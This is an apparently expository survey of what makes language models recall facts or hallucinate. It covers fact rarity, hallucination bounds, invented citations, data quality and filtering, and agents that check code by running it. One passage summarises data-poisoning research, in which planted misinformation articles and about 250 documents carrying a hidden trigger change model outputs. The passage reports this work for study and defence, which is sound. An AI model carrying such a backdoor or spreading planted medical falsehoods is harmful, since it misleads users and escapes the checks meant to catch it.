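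Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about obscure things are harder by measuring how well people answered the same kind of questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern.

To test causation directly, the team also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages, then removed every document relevant to a sample of trivia questions and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on questions that had few, because the first model had also done badly on those. The deletion removed about 30% of the collection, so the second model had less training and was slightly worse overall, which could explain a small drop in accuracy but hardly one this large.

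Adding more text from other sources would probably not help much with rare facts. Five large text collections built by different teams mostly agreed on which facts were common and which were rare, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Larger models did better, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated, by extrapolating from BLOOM, that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, several million times BLOOM's size, to match people on rare questions. Giving models the right Wikipedia passage worked far better. Accuracy rose most on rare questions, so that models did better on them than on common ones, as people do. An ordinary keyword search that returned three paragraphs also helped most with rare facts, although it was slightly worse at finding the relevant text for them.

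Later experiments support the causal link and complicate it. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) trained models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, with artificial tasks inserted at controlled frequencies. The larger models learned rare tasks that the smaller ones did not. These tasks involved patterns that a model can generalise, so a model also needs enough examples to learn a rule, even though the examples can all be different.

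Varied wording matters as well as the number of mentions. In controlled experiments in *Facts in Stats* (2025), models could answer questions about a fact only if the training text stated it in several different sentence patterns, and more paraphrases greatly improved recall. A hundred copies of one sentence are therefore much less useful than a hundred independent mentions.

How often a fact is repeated does not fully determine whether a model learns or retains it. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a model with one billion parameters at intervals during training. Between tests, the model learned about 8% of the facts that appeared only one to ten times and forgot roughly 5% of those that appeared more than a thousand times.

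### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala used the rarity of some facts to derive a mathematical lower bound on how often a model makes things up. Their argument relies on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't give that person's birthday. Almost the same reasoning applies to a new statement from the same kind of source, so there is about a 20% chance that it concerns someone whose birthday the training text never gave.

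A *base model*, which has gone through pretraining but not post-training, learns to imitate its training text. If it is calibrated, it states birthdays about as often as the text does, including in the 20% or so of cases where it has no basis for choosing a date. Only one of 365 dates is right for each of these people, so nearly all of these statements will be false. The model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

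Kalai and Vempala proved this for a model that writes freely. Kalai and colleagues extended it in 2025 to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". In their proof, the model sorts statements about people's birthdays into true and false. Half the statements are true, and half give a random wrong date. The model labels a statement true if it gives the date a probability above 1 in 364. They show that a model's rate of false answers is at least about twice its error rate at this sorting task. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can do no better than chance and sorts half the statements about that person wrongly. If statements about such people make up 20% of the total, the sorting error is at least 10%, and the rate of false answers is at least about 20%.

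The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples that state a fact of this kind, s is the share of them whose subject appears only once, and E is the number of possible wrong answers. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to answers it rates above a blind guess and how often those answers occur in the text. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates and a billion examples, the two middle terms subtract only about one percentage point, leaving 19% minus δ. With a million examples they subtract more than 12 points, so the guarantee is much weaker. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, if the model gave these answers too much or too little probability overall, correcting that would improve its predictions.

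The proof also assumes that the training text is free of errors, that each fact has a single fixed wording, that one person's birthday reveals nothing about another's, and that questions cover the facts in the same proportions as the text does. The last assumption matters because the 20% is a share of statements, not people. If one celebrity's birthday appears 800 times and 200 other people's appear once each, s is still 20%, although nearly everyone appears only once. Someone who asks mainly about the 200 should expect an error rate far above the bound.

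Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship using very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 statements about films and varied the share that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The rate stayed well below the share of single mentions because miscalibration also rose, which the bound allows.

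The researchers then repeated some of the training examples on purpose, making the models overconfident about those facts. Repeating as few as 5% of the examples cut false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, although the reduction was statistically significant in only six of eight set-ups. The repetition made the models more likely to state facts they had already learned well, but taught them nothing new about rare facts.

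### What the bound does not cover

The bound does not explain invented academic references, the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a paper nobody cites usually appears on its authors' websites and in several indexes, so few references appear only once. They see no statistical reason for a model to invent titles and suggest that limited capacity may be the cause instead. Their examples of facts that do appear only once include unremarkable details in the minutes of public meetings.

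The bound also doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues note that a program could look up a fixed set of answers in a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would predict text poorly, so a large δ would cancel the bound. Post-training can move a model in that direction. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Whether a model learns to abstain or to guess during post-training depends partly on how developers grade its answers.

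Some of the assumptions are also too strict for domains with more structure than birthdays, such as science, where existing knowledge makes some new statements much more plausible than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) show in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model would have essentially no chance of stating a true fact it had not read. They replaced the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and trained models on data from materials science and genomics. Models whose data contained more facts that appeared only once correctly predicted more results published after their training. Rare facts can therefore help a model in a structured domain, even though they lead it to guess wrongly about birthdays.

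*Innovation* (2026) adds that with weaker assumptions about how facts are distributed, the bound's error term grows with the amount of training text until the bound guarantees nothing. Even where all the assumptions hold, calculating the bound for law or medicine requires counting how many of the domain's facts appear once in the training text. Developers of the leading models keep that text private, so outsiders cannot count them.

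### Invented references and citation counts

The bound does not cover references, but how often a reference is repeated in the training text still predicts whether a model gets it right. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics, with instructions to leave a field blank if unsure, and checked all 100 references by hand. Only 15 were completely correct. Another 68 matched a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 were invented.

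A model can invent a reference by combining parts of real ones. When asked for papers on a marketing technique, GPT-4.1 cited one that did not exist. The reference used two surnames from one real paper, the start of another paper's title and the name of a real journal, all common enough for the model to have learned them.

Among the references that matched a real paper, accuracy rose with the number of citations, which Niimi used as a stand-in for how often a reference was repeated in the training text. The correlation between the logarithm of the citation count and the similarity of the generated reference to the real one was 0.75. Accuracy climbed most steeply at around 90 citations, and above about 1,200 the model reproduced references almost word for word. It got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than journals and page numbers. A generated reference can therefore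 have the right title and first author but the wrong journal or page numbers, so finding a real paper with that title does not confirm the rest.

That study covers one model and one broad field. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change to preventing school dropout in rural areas. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 by how well its details matched a real work and whether that work was relevant to the topic. Using 16 models with published sizes, they fitted this formula:

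quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex, a public index. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0 and 1 and is almost straight in between. Model size alone explains 42% of the variance in quality, and topic size explains another 18 points. The remaining 40% depends on things the formula leaves out, such as how each developer trained its models.

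In the middle of the range, straight-line fits are easier to use. In these fits, the score rises by about 0.08 with ten times as many works on a topic and by about 0.22 with ten times as many parameters. If a model with 70 billion parameters scores 0.50 on a topic with 1,000 works, it should score about 0.58 on a topic with 10,000 works and 0.66 on one with 100,000. A similar model with 700 billion parameters should score about 0.72 on the original topic. The sigmoid is steeper than the straight lines at its midpoint, so it gives 0.61 for the topic with 10,000 works and 0.81 for the larger model.

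Topic size is only a proxy for repetition, because the papers in a topic with 100 widely discussed papers may each be mentioned more often than those in a topic with 10,000 obscure ones. The task also favours large topics regardless of how well a model learned any one paper. A model asked about climate change can pick ten famous works out of about 1.2 million, while a model asked about school dropout in rural areas has to name ten out of 32.

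The citation counts of the correct references are better evidence for repetition, because they concern individual papers. Smith and colleagues found that the papers Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model could recall less famous work.

The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout, the topics at the two extremes. Across all 24 topics, this model's quality had almost no correlation with topic size (0.02), which Smith and colleagues attribute to the model getting nearly everything right. Most other models showed a clear relationship, with a median correlation of 0.55. Smith co-founded the service that checked the references. The other authors compared its results with human judgements and found agreement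 in 94.4% of cases. The service never accepted an invented reference as real.

The results may explain why models invented references almost twice as often in structural engineering as in AI research. People discuss well-known AI papers in blogs, course notes and software documentation, and probably write much less online about papers on bridge girders. Nobody has yet counted mentions in the training text to confirm this.

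### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) show in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that when the best models fail on a rare fact, they have often stored the fact but cannot recall it. Researchers had long assumed that such facts were missing from a model's parameters. The team took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested separately whether 13 models had stored each fact and whether they could recall it.

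One of the facts is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test storage, the researchers gave the model the Wikipedia passage up to just before the answer, and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about what came next. They counted a fact as stored, or *encoded*, if most of the model's answers on either task were right. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage. Two asked where Oasis first played, in different words, and two asked which band first played at the Boardwalk. The model had to get most of its answers right on each of the four questions.

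GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Yet without reasoning first, leading models failed to recall 25–33% of them. When the models could reason by writing out intermediate text before answering, the failures fell to 11–12%. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly.

Popularity affected recall much more than storage. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the least visited and most visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. The figures in the last row come from adding the gains that Calderon and colleagues report.

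| Gemini 3 Pro | Popular pages | Rarely visited pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 points |
| Encoded facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21 points |
| Encoded facts recalled with reasoning | about 96% | about 83% | about 13 points |

Part of the overall difference between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two tests, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly, so a model that answers three counts as having "failed to recall" the fact. The passage also gives the model about 100 words of hints, although the researchers tried to exclude answers it could guess. None of this explains the difference between popular and rarely visited pages, because the same definitions apply to both.

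Repetition therefore seems to make a fact easier to recall as well as more likely to be stored. If the training text mentions a fact in many contexts, many questions will resemble one of them. The model may recall a rare fact only when the question closely follows the original sentence. The direction of the question matters for a similar reason. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when it reversed the order. The reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the model could recognise answers that it could not produce.

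Calderon and colleagues think it unlikely that reasoning helps by letting the model deduce the answer from other facts, since their questions need no chain of deductions and reasoning recovered only 5–20% of the facts that models had not encoded. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) propose that reasoning helps because the model writes down related facts, which bring it closer to the answer. If the model invents one of these facts, its final answer is also more likely to be wrong.

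*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not, by default, use reasoning as well as they could to recall facts stored in their parameters, and that RLVR can train them to do it better. Developers could therefore improve recall to some extent without adding text or parameters.

### Facts outside Wikipedia

Calderon and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sources. Wikipedia covers fairly prominent subjects, and developers probably give it priority in training. Other websites also copy and paraphrase it, so even the text of a rarely visited Wikipedia page may be repeated more often than most of what people have written.

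*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Some ask for a computer scientist's area of research and one real paper, system, co-author or institution connected with that person. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably answer these questions for researchers with 10 to 50 citations. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, which explained 91% of the variance. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although models have improved quickly at reasoning without getting larger.

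The relationship with size is probably weaker than the 91% suggests. While building the test, Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which favours larger models. The test also cannot distinguish facts a model never stored from facts it failed to recall. But if leading models had stored nearly everything and only struggled to recall it, better training methods should have brought some improvement at a fixed size, and Li found no statistically significant improvement.

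Whether a model fails to store a fact or fails to recall it probably depends on how rare the fact is. The best models have stored most of what Wikipedia says but sometimes have trouble recalling it, so reasoning helps. They may have stored little or nothing about a researcher with 20 citations, and reasoning longer could make their answers worse by giving them more chances to invent something and build on it.

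### Law, medicine and local knowledge

If the reliability of a model's recall depends heavily on how often a fact is repeated in the training text, differences within a domain should often be larger than differences between domains. A famous Supreme Court decision appears in textbooks, news reports and thousands of later judgments. A 1963 Arkansas case about a 79-acre farm, the subject of a question in AA-Omniscience, probably appears only in the judgment and a few databases. A model's average accuracy in law would then depend mostly on how many of the test questions are about famous cases and how many are about obscure ones.

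Badhe and colleagues describe this pattern in their survey of research on rare knowledge. Models do well on bar exam questions but often hallucinate about local statutes, lower-court procedural rules and rarely cited cases. This is a problem for lawyers, who need help finding an obscure case that fits their client's situation more often than they need help remembering a famous one.

Medicine should follow the same pattern, with models recalling common conditions well and rare ones poorly. In one study that Badhe and colleagues cite, open models missed about 60% of the rare diseases in a set of patient cases, even when the prompt included the relevant signs and symptoms. This is only indirect evidence about recall, because the models also had to connect the symptoms to a diagnosis, but a model can hardly do that if it has read very little about the disease. The leading closed models might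 do better.

Models should be especially unreliable on local knowledge, because it is seldom repeated in the training text. Badhe and colleagues report that models can rank American holidays by popularity quite accurately but do much worse with culturally important events in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia, which people have written less about online. Within a single country, the rules of a small town's planning office should be harder for a model to recall than national law, even if they are simpler. A search engine should help most with facts like these, as it did in Kandpal and colleagues' experiment, provided they are online.

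## How clean and consistent the training text is

A small town's planning rules can be hard for a model to learn even if many websites repeat them, because thousands of other towns have published similar rules with different details. How much repetition helps therefore depends on what else the training text contains. Developers often call good training text "clean", a word that covers four separate properties.

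### Four kinds of cleanliness

Text can be clean in four ways: nearly all of it is relevant to what people will ask, few of its statements are false, its sources seldom contradict each other, or its facts seldom change with date or place. A domain can do well on one of these and badly on another. The ratings below are rough judgements based on how people write and publish in each domain, not measurements.

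| Domain | Irrelevant text | False statements | Contradictions | Facts that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Little | Few | Few | Almost none |
| Programming | Some | Few in published code, more in forum posts | Some | Many, with each software version |
| Case law | A lot, since judgments record details about the parties | Few | Some, since courts disagree | Many, by jurisdiction and over time |
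| Medicine | Some | Few in journals, many on the open web | Many | Many, as experts revise their guidance |

Programmers often run their code before sharing it, which removes many mistakes. Code that runs can still give wrong results, though, and people post broken code when they ask for help. Courts and legal publishers check judgments carefully, but a rule that holds in Texas may not hold in Ohio. Medical advice still online includes both a recommendation from American paediatricians in 2000 that high-risk infants avoid peanuts until the age of three and US guidelines that, since 2017, have recommended introducing them in the first year.

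Medical notation also varies between countries. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, which American laboratories report as a percentage and European ones in millimoles per mole. "OD" means "once daily" in Britain and "right eye" in North America. A model could confuse the two meanings even if all its training text was correct.

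### How irrelevant text reduces what a model stores

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much irrelevant text reduces a model's capacity for facts. They wrote short biographies of invented people in varied wording, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They chose nearly all of these at random, so a model could not work them out and the researchers could calculate exactly how much information the details contained.

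They measured this information in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. A person's details have about 212 trillion possible combinations, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 47.6, so it takes 47.6 bits to specify one combination. Leaving aside the bits needed for the names, a model's capacity in bits per parameter is:

capacity = N × (47.6 − u) / P

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models of very different sizes could store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the biographies of roughly four million people. When each fact appeared 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

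Allen-Zhu and Li then trained models on text in which these biographies made up only one eighth. The rest, which they call junk, described people from a pool of 100 million, so large that the model could learn almost nothing about any of them. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, which made training eight times as long, but capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. The table converts the reported factors into approximate bits per parameter.

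| Appearances of each useful fact | No junk | Seven eighths junk | Seven eighths junk, useful text labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 300 | not given | 0.33 | 1 |
| 600 | not given | 0.67 | not given |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.77 | not given |

More repetition recovered much of the loss. Allen-Zhu and Li report that a loss of a factor of 1.3 remained after 1,000 appearances, but they compare this with junk-free text at only 100 appearances. Compared with junk-free text at 1,000 appearances, the loss is a factor of about 2.6.

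Starting every useful biography with the same special marker also reduced the loss at 100 appearances from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, although nobody had told the model what the marker meant. In ordinary training text, the website's name could serve the same purpose.

The junk had the same form as the useful biographies and was neither false nor badly written. It did harm because it contained a huge number of facts that each appeared too rarely to learn. When the same seven eighths of the training text instead held facts about only 1,000 people, repeated many times, capacity for the useful facts did not fall.

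Repeating facts more often does not always make up for diluting them with other text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on invented biographies mixed with real web text. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the text, but about 80% of their facts when they made up 40%. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from them, even after each one had appeared about 3,000 times.

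Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. Training uses capacity where it most improves prediction, and general patterns in web text improve prediction more than a biography that makes up a tiny part of the whole. Models learned more when the researchers discarded some biographies, so that each remaining one appeared more often, or rewrote them more compactly. The web text had itself been filtered for quality, so even clean text can crowd out rare facts. The percentages do not apply to leading models, because the threshold falls as models grow.

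Source labels also help with real text, though less. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model whose training documents began with their web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to reach the average test score that otherwise took 100 billion. Labels giving only a topic or a quality score made no difference, and *Beyond URLs* (2025) also found that detailed labels helped and coarse ones didn't. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) replaced the addresses with random strings and got the same benefit, so the labels probably work by showing which documents belong together. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a released model whose training documents began with their type, language, domain and source.

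### Filtering web pages for educational value

Developers can also remove poor text before training. For FineWeb-Edu, described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), a language model rated 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. The team used these ratings to build a faster program to score the whole FineWeb collection. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 reduced the collection from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), while a threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion.

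The team compared the filtered and unfiltered text by training models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. Filtering raised the score on the MMLU exam from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a test of school science, from 46% to 57%. Corrected for guessing, the MMLU score rose from about 11% to 16%. The overall MMLU score does not show whether law gained as much as medicine. School science probably gained more because teaching material covers it heavily.

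Later results are mixed. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) applied a similar filter to Arabic web pages. The filter kept 137 billion words, while a rival filter kept 171 billion, and the model trained on the smaller collection was more accurate across ten tests. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) started from FineWeb-Edu and tried to improve on it with a more detailed filter. Gains on MMLU and a harder version of it were close to zero, and results on a test of common sense were mixed. The best average on general tasks came from combining the filtered pages with good general web text.

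These filters score pages on how useful they would be for teaching, not on whether they are true, so a clear explanation of outdated medical advice could easily pass. Filtering can also make some facts more frequent. FineWeb-Edu contains less than a tenth of the original text, so if the filter kept every page that stated a particular school fact, that fact would appear more than ten times as often per token. The higher scores could come from more repetition, less irrelevant text or both.

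### Small amounts of misinformation

False statements in training text can make a model produce more harmful content. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues planted false medical articles in the Pile, a popular collection of training text. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary, describes this as a simulated attack. Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the main result: replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. The 2,000 articles cost five dollars to generate.

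The headline figure of 0.001% makes the models sound more fragile than they were. Only a small part of any general text collection is about vaccines, so false articles made up far more than 0.001% of what the model read about them. An increase of 4.8% is also much less than the total breakdown that Tangermann describes. According to NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, standard medical benchmarks did not detect the altered models, which is more worrying. The team also built a checker that compares a model's statements with a database of medical relationships, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation.

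The number of planted documents may matter more than their share of the training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 documents had a similar effect on models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Those documents taught the models to respond to a hidden trigger, and nothing else in the text contradicted them. The result may not apply to a false claim about vaccines, because the text also contains many true ones. It is more likely to apply to a false claim about a drug that few people have written about.

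Models do not always repeat a falsehood they have read. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) trained a small model on altered facts, such as "the capital of Germany is Paris". For facts the model had not previously known, it gave the false version 55.6% of the time, the correct version 7.1% of the time and neither 37.2% of the time.

False text can also affect a model that answers direct questions correctly. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) compared models trained on false documents with models trained on matched true ones. Even when a model answered a factual question correctly, the false version could influence its choices in a card game that depended on the same fact. Other models trained on misleading Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires generated claims that police had arrested people for arson, even when they did not repeat the posts' inflated number of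 arrests. Tests of factual recall, such as the medical benchmarks, would miss some of these effects.

### Training on contradictory versions of a fact

When sources disagree, a model might learn the more common version, the better-written one or the one that fits a general rule. Krestnikov tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) by training models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some runs the errors were random, while in others the wrong solutions to a given type of problem all had the same systematic error.

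Krestnikov measured the share of probability that a model gave to the correct solution:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + ΣP(wrong))

The sum covers every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. Against random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%, while smaller models did not favor correct solutions. Against systematic errors, scores stayed close to 50% at every size after adjusting for solution length. Models of up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, scoring about 55–57% against random errors and about 50% against systematic ones. Models did favor correct solutions over one systematic error of a different design, and Krestnikov does not know why.

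Scattered mistakes, such as slips in students' solutions, therefore do less damage than a myth repeated in the same form on thousands of pages. This may make models more reliable in mathematics and programming than in medicine, where an outdated recommendation can appear in almost identical words on many websites. Frequency had a stronger effect than truth in these experiments. Models preferred the false version in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed a systematic error, and in 90% when 80% did.

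Style also has some influence on which facts a model favors. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained a model on conflicting biographies of the same invented people, in equal numbers. It preferred facts from newspaper-style text to those from novel-style text in 64% of comparisons, and facts from correctly spelled text to those from misspelled text in 59.5%. In another experiment, two invented groups of newspapers supplied conflicting facts, and other documents mostly agreed with one group. The model came to prefer that group's version of new facts too. Such preferences help when a journal contradicts a careless forum post, but much less when old medical guidance contradicts new guidance, because both are formal and well edited.

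Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, examined what happens inside a model that has learned two versions of the same fact. They trained one copy of GPT-2 XL on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom also had a second biography naming a different university or employer. They trained another copy without the second biographies. As the models processed a question through their 48 layers, uncertainty about the answer fell in both until the last eight, where it rose in the model with conflicting facts and kept falling in the other. Three other models showed the same pattern. A model could in principle use this uncertainty to decide when to abstain, though post-training that rewards guessing would discourage it.

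### Facts that depend on date or place

Sources can contradict each other even if each was correct when it was written. For forty years, American federal courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine, which required them to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court overruled it in 2024, but thousands of earlier judgments state the old rule. A model has to learn the date along with the rule, or it may give the old one because it is more common in the training text.

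DynamicQA is a set of questions about facts that are fixed, change over time or depend on someone's viewpoint. Pham and colleagues note that models are less certain about disputed facts than about settled ones. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were less likely to change their answers about changeable facts when the prompt supplied new information. Whether a fact was changeable predicted this better than its popularity did. Giving a model the latest guideline may therefore work least well for facts that have often changed.

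Models don't always do best in the domains with the cleanest and most consistent training text. Programming facts change with every software release, perhaps faster than most law, yet models are very good at programming. A program that uses an outdated function usually fails when someone runs it, whereas a legal memo based on an outdated rule can look sound.

### Separating cleanliness from repetition

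Clean text is often also repeated in the training data. For example, editors check Wikipedia, and other websites copy it, so a model may recall its contents well because they are clean or because they are repeated. Real facts are difficult to compare because, as *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out, estimating how often a fact appears is hard even with full access to the training text. Most experiments that separate the two causes therefore use invented facts and fairly small models.

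Allen-Zhu and Li provide the clearest evidence that the surrounding text matters in its own right, since they kept each useful fact at 100 appearances and still saw a 20-fold loss. However, they tested irrelevant text, not falsehoods. Studies by Krestnikov and by Li and colleagues kept the competing versions equally common and found that scattered errors and informal writing put a version at a modest disadvantage. Giving one version a 60% majority had a larger effect than either. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) similarly found that when conflicting claims were in the prompt instead of the training text, repeating one could overcome a model's preference for a more credible source.

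Case law tests this explanation well because its text contains few false statements, yet models still make many mistakes about it. A model that invents a case usually cannot have copied the error, since no document in its training text mentions that case. The AA-Omniscience question about which county contained an Arkansas farm is probably hard because few sources repeat the answer, not because sources disagree about it.

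Irrelevant text may still contribute to such failures. A collection of law reports contains millions of accurate details about parties, properties and dates, most of which appear only once or twice. For training purposes, the collection resembles the junk in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, however well it is edited.

Contradictory and changing facts can explain a different set of legal errors, in which a model states a real rule from the wrong state or decade. Researchers could measure how common these errors are by checking whether each wrong answer is correct elsewhere or was correct in the past. The remedy also differs, because finding the judgment is enough to show which county contained the farm, but a lawyer relying on a judgment for a rule also has to check whether a later court overruled it.

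## Checking answers by running them

When a Python program calls a function that a library no longer has, Python stops at that line and prints an error message with the function's name. A model that can run the program can then find the replacement and try again before anyone sees the mistake. This executable feedback works while the model is in use and doesn't change its parameters, unlike the rewards developers give during training for passing tests.

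### The run-and-revise loop

A coding agent combines a model with software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. To fix a bug, it usually works like this:

1. It reads the bug report and searches the project for the code responsible, sometimes running a short script to reproduce the bug.
2. It edits the code.
3. It runs a command that starts the tests.
4. It reads the output, which lists the failed tests and the lines where errors occurred.
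5. If a test failed, it edits the code and runs the tests again. If they all passed, it submits the change.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, examined 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench, the family of problems that includes SWE-bench Verified. Agents ran tests 8.8 times per task on average, from 2 to about 19 times depending on the agent and model. Test runs later in a task passed more often. For one agent, the share that passed rose from 42% in the first third of its work to 72% in the last third.

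The project's existing tests reflect what its developers intended, but they usually passed while the bug was there, so they mainly show whether a change has broken something else. The agent often has to write a new test to check the fix. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) notes that such tests can expose unusual cases, but can also misdirect the repair if the agent has misunderstood what the program should do.

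### How much an imperfect checker helps

Suppose each attempt at a task is right with probability p, independently of the others. A checker accepts every right answer and accepts a wrong one with probability f. If the model keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer, then:

probability that the accepted answer is right = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If 60% of a model's answers are right (p = 0.6) and 10% of its wrong answers pass the check (f = 0.1), then 100 attempts produce 60 right answers, which all pass, and 40 wrong ones, of which 4 pass. So 60 of the 64 accepted answers, or 94%, are right. The table shows the result for other values of p and f.

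| Right on a single attempt | f = 1 (no checker) | f = 0.5 | f = 0.1 | f = 0.01 | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% | 100% |

An imperfect checker is much less useful on tasks that the model usually gets wrong, and making more attempts doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are right. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) demonstrated this with short programming exercises. Each exercise came with a few tests, which served as the checker, and a much larger set of hidden tests showed which accepted programs were right. Weaker models' accepted programs failed the hidden tests more often. For some models, even unlimited attempts could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

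A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so f is zero. It may fail to confirm a correct proof in the time available, but the model can try again. When f is above zero, rejecting right answers also lowers accuracy. If the checker in the first example rejected half of the right answers, 88% of accepted answers would be right instead of 94%.

Whether to keep trying also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 10% of its wrong answers (f = 0.1), then 10 right and 9 wrong answers are accepted per 100 attempts. If a hidden bug does twice as much harm as a correct program does good, it would be better not to use the model. Stroebl and colleagues found that when bugs were counted as harmful, the best limit was often five attempts or fewer, even if attempts were free. The exercises still unsolved by then were mostly hard ones, and an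 accepted program for those was more likely to be wrong.

### Errors over a long task

A small chance of error at each step becomes a large one over many steps. If each step is right 98% of the time and one wrong step ruins the result, a 20-step task succeeds only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰).

Suppose the model checks each step before going on, using a checker that catches nine out of ten wrong steps, and redoes any step that fails the check. Each accepted step is then right 99.8% of the time, and the whole task succeeds 96% of the time. A single check at the end that also misses one in ten wrong results (f = 0.1) does almost as well, at 95%, but the model has to repeat the whole task whenever the result fails the check.

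Over 200 steps, the difference is much larger. Success falls to 2% without checks and 15% with a check at the end, compared with 67% with a check after every step. Checking only at the end also takes nearly nine attempts at the whole task on average. In programming, an agent can check each step by testing each function before building on it.

Step-by-step checks are less dependable if the checker is a trained model, because its mistakes also accumulate. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows that sampling methods that can backtrack to earlier steps and redo them reduce this problem.

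### When errors are not independent

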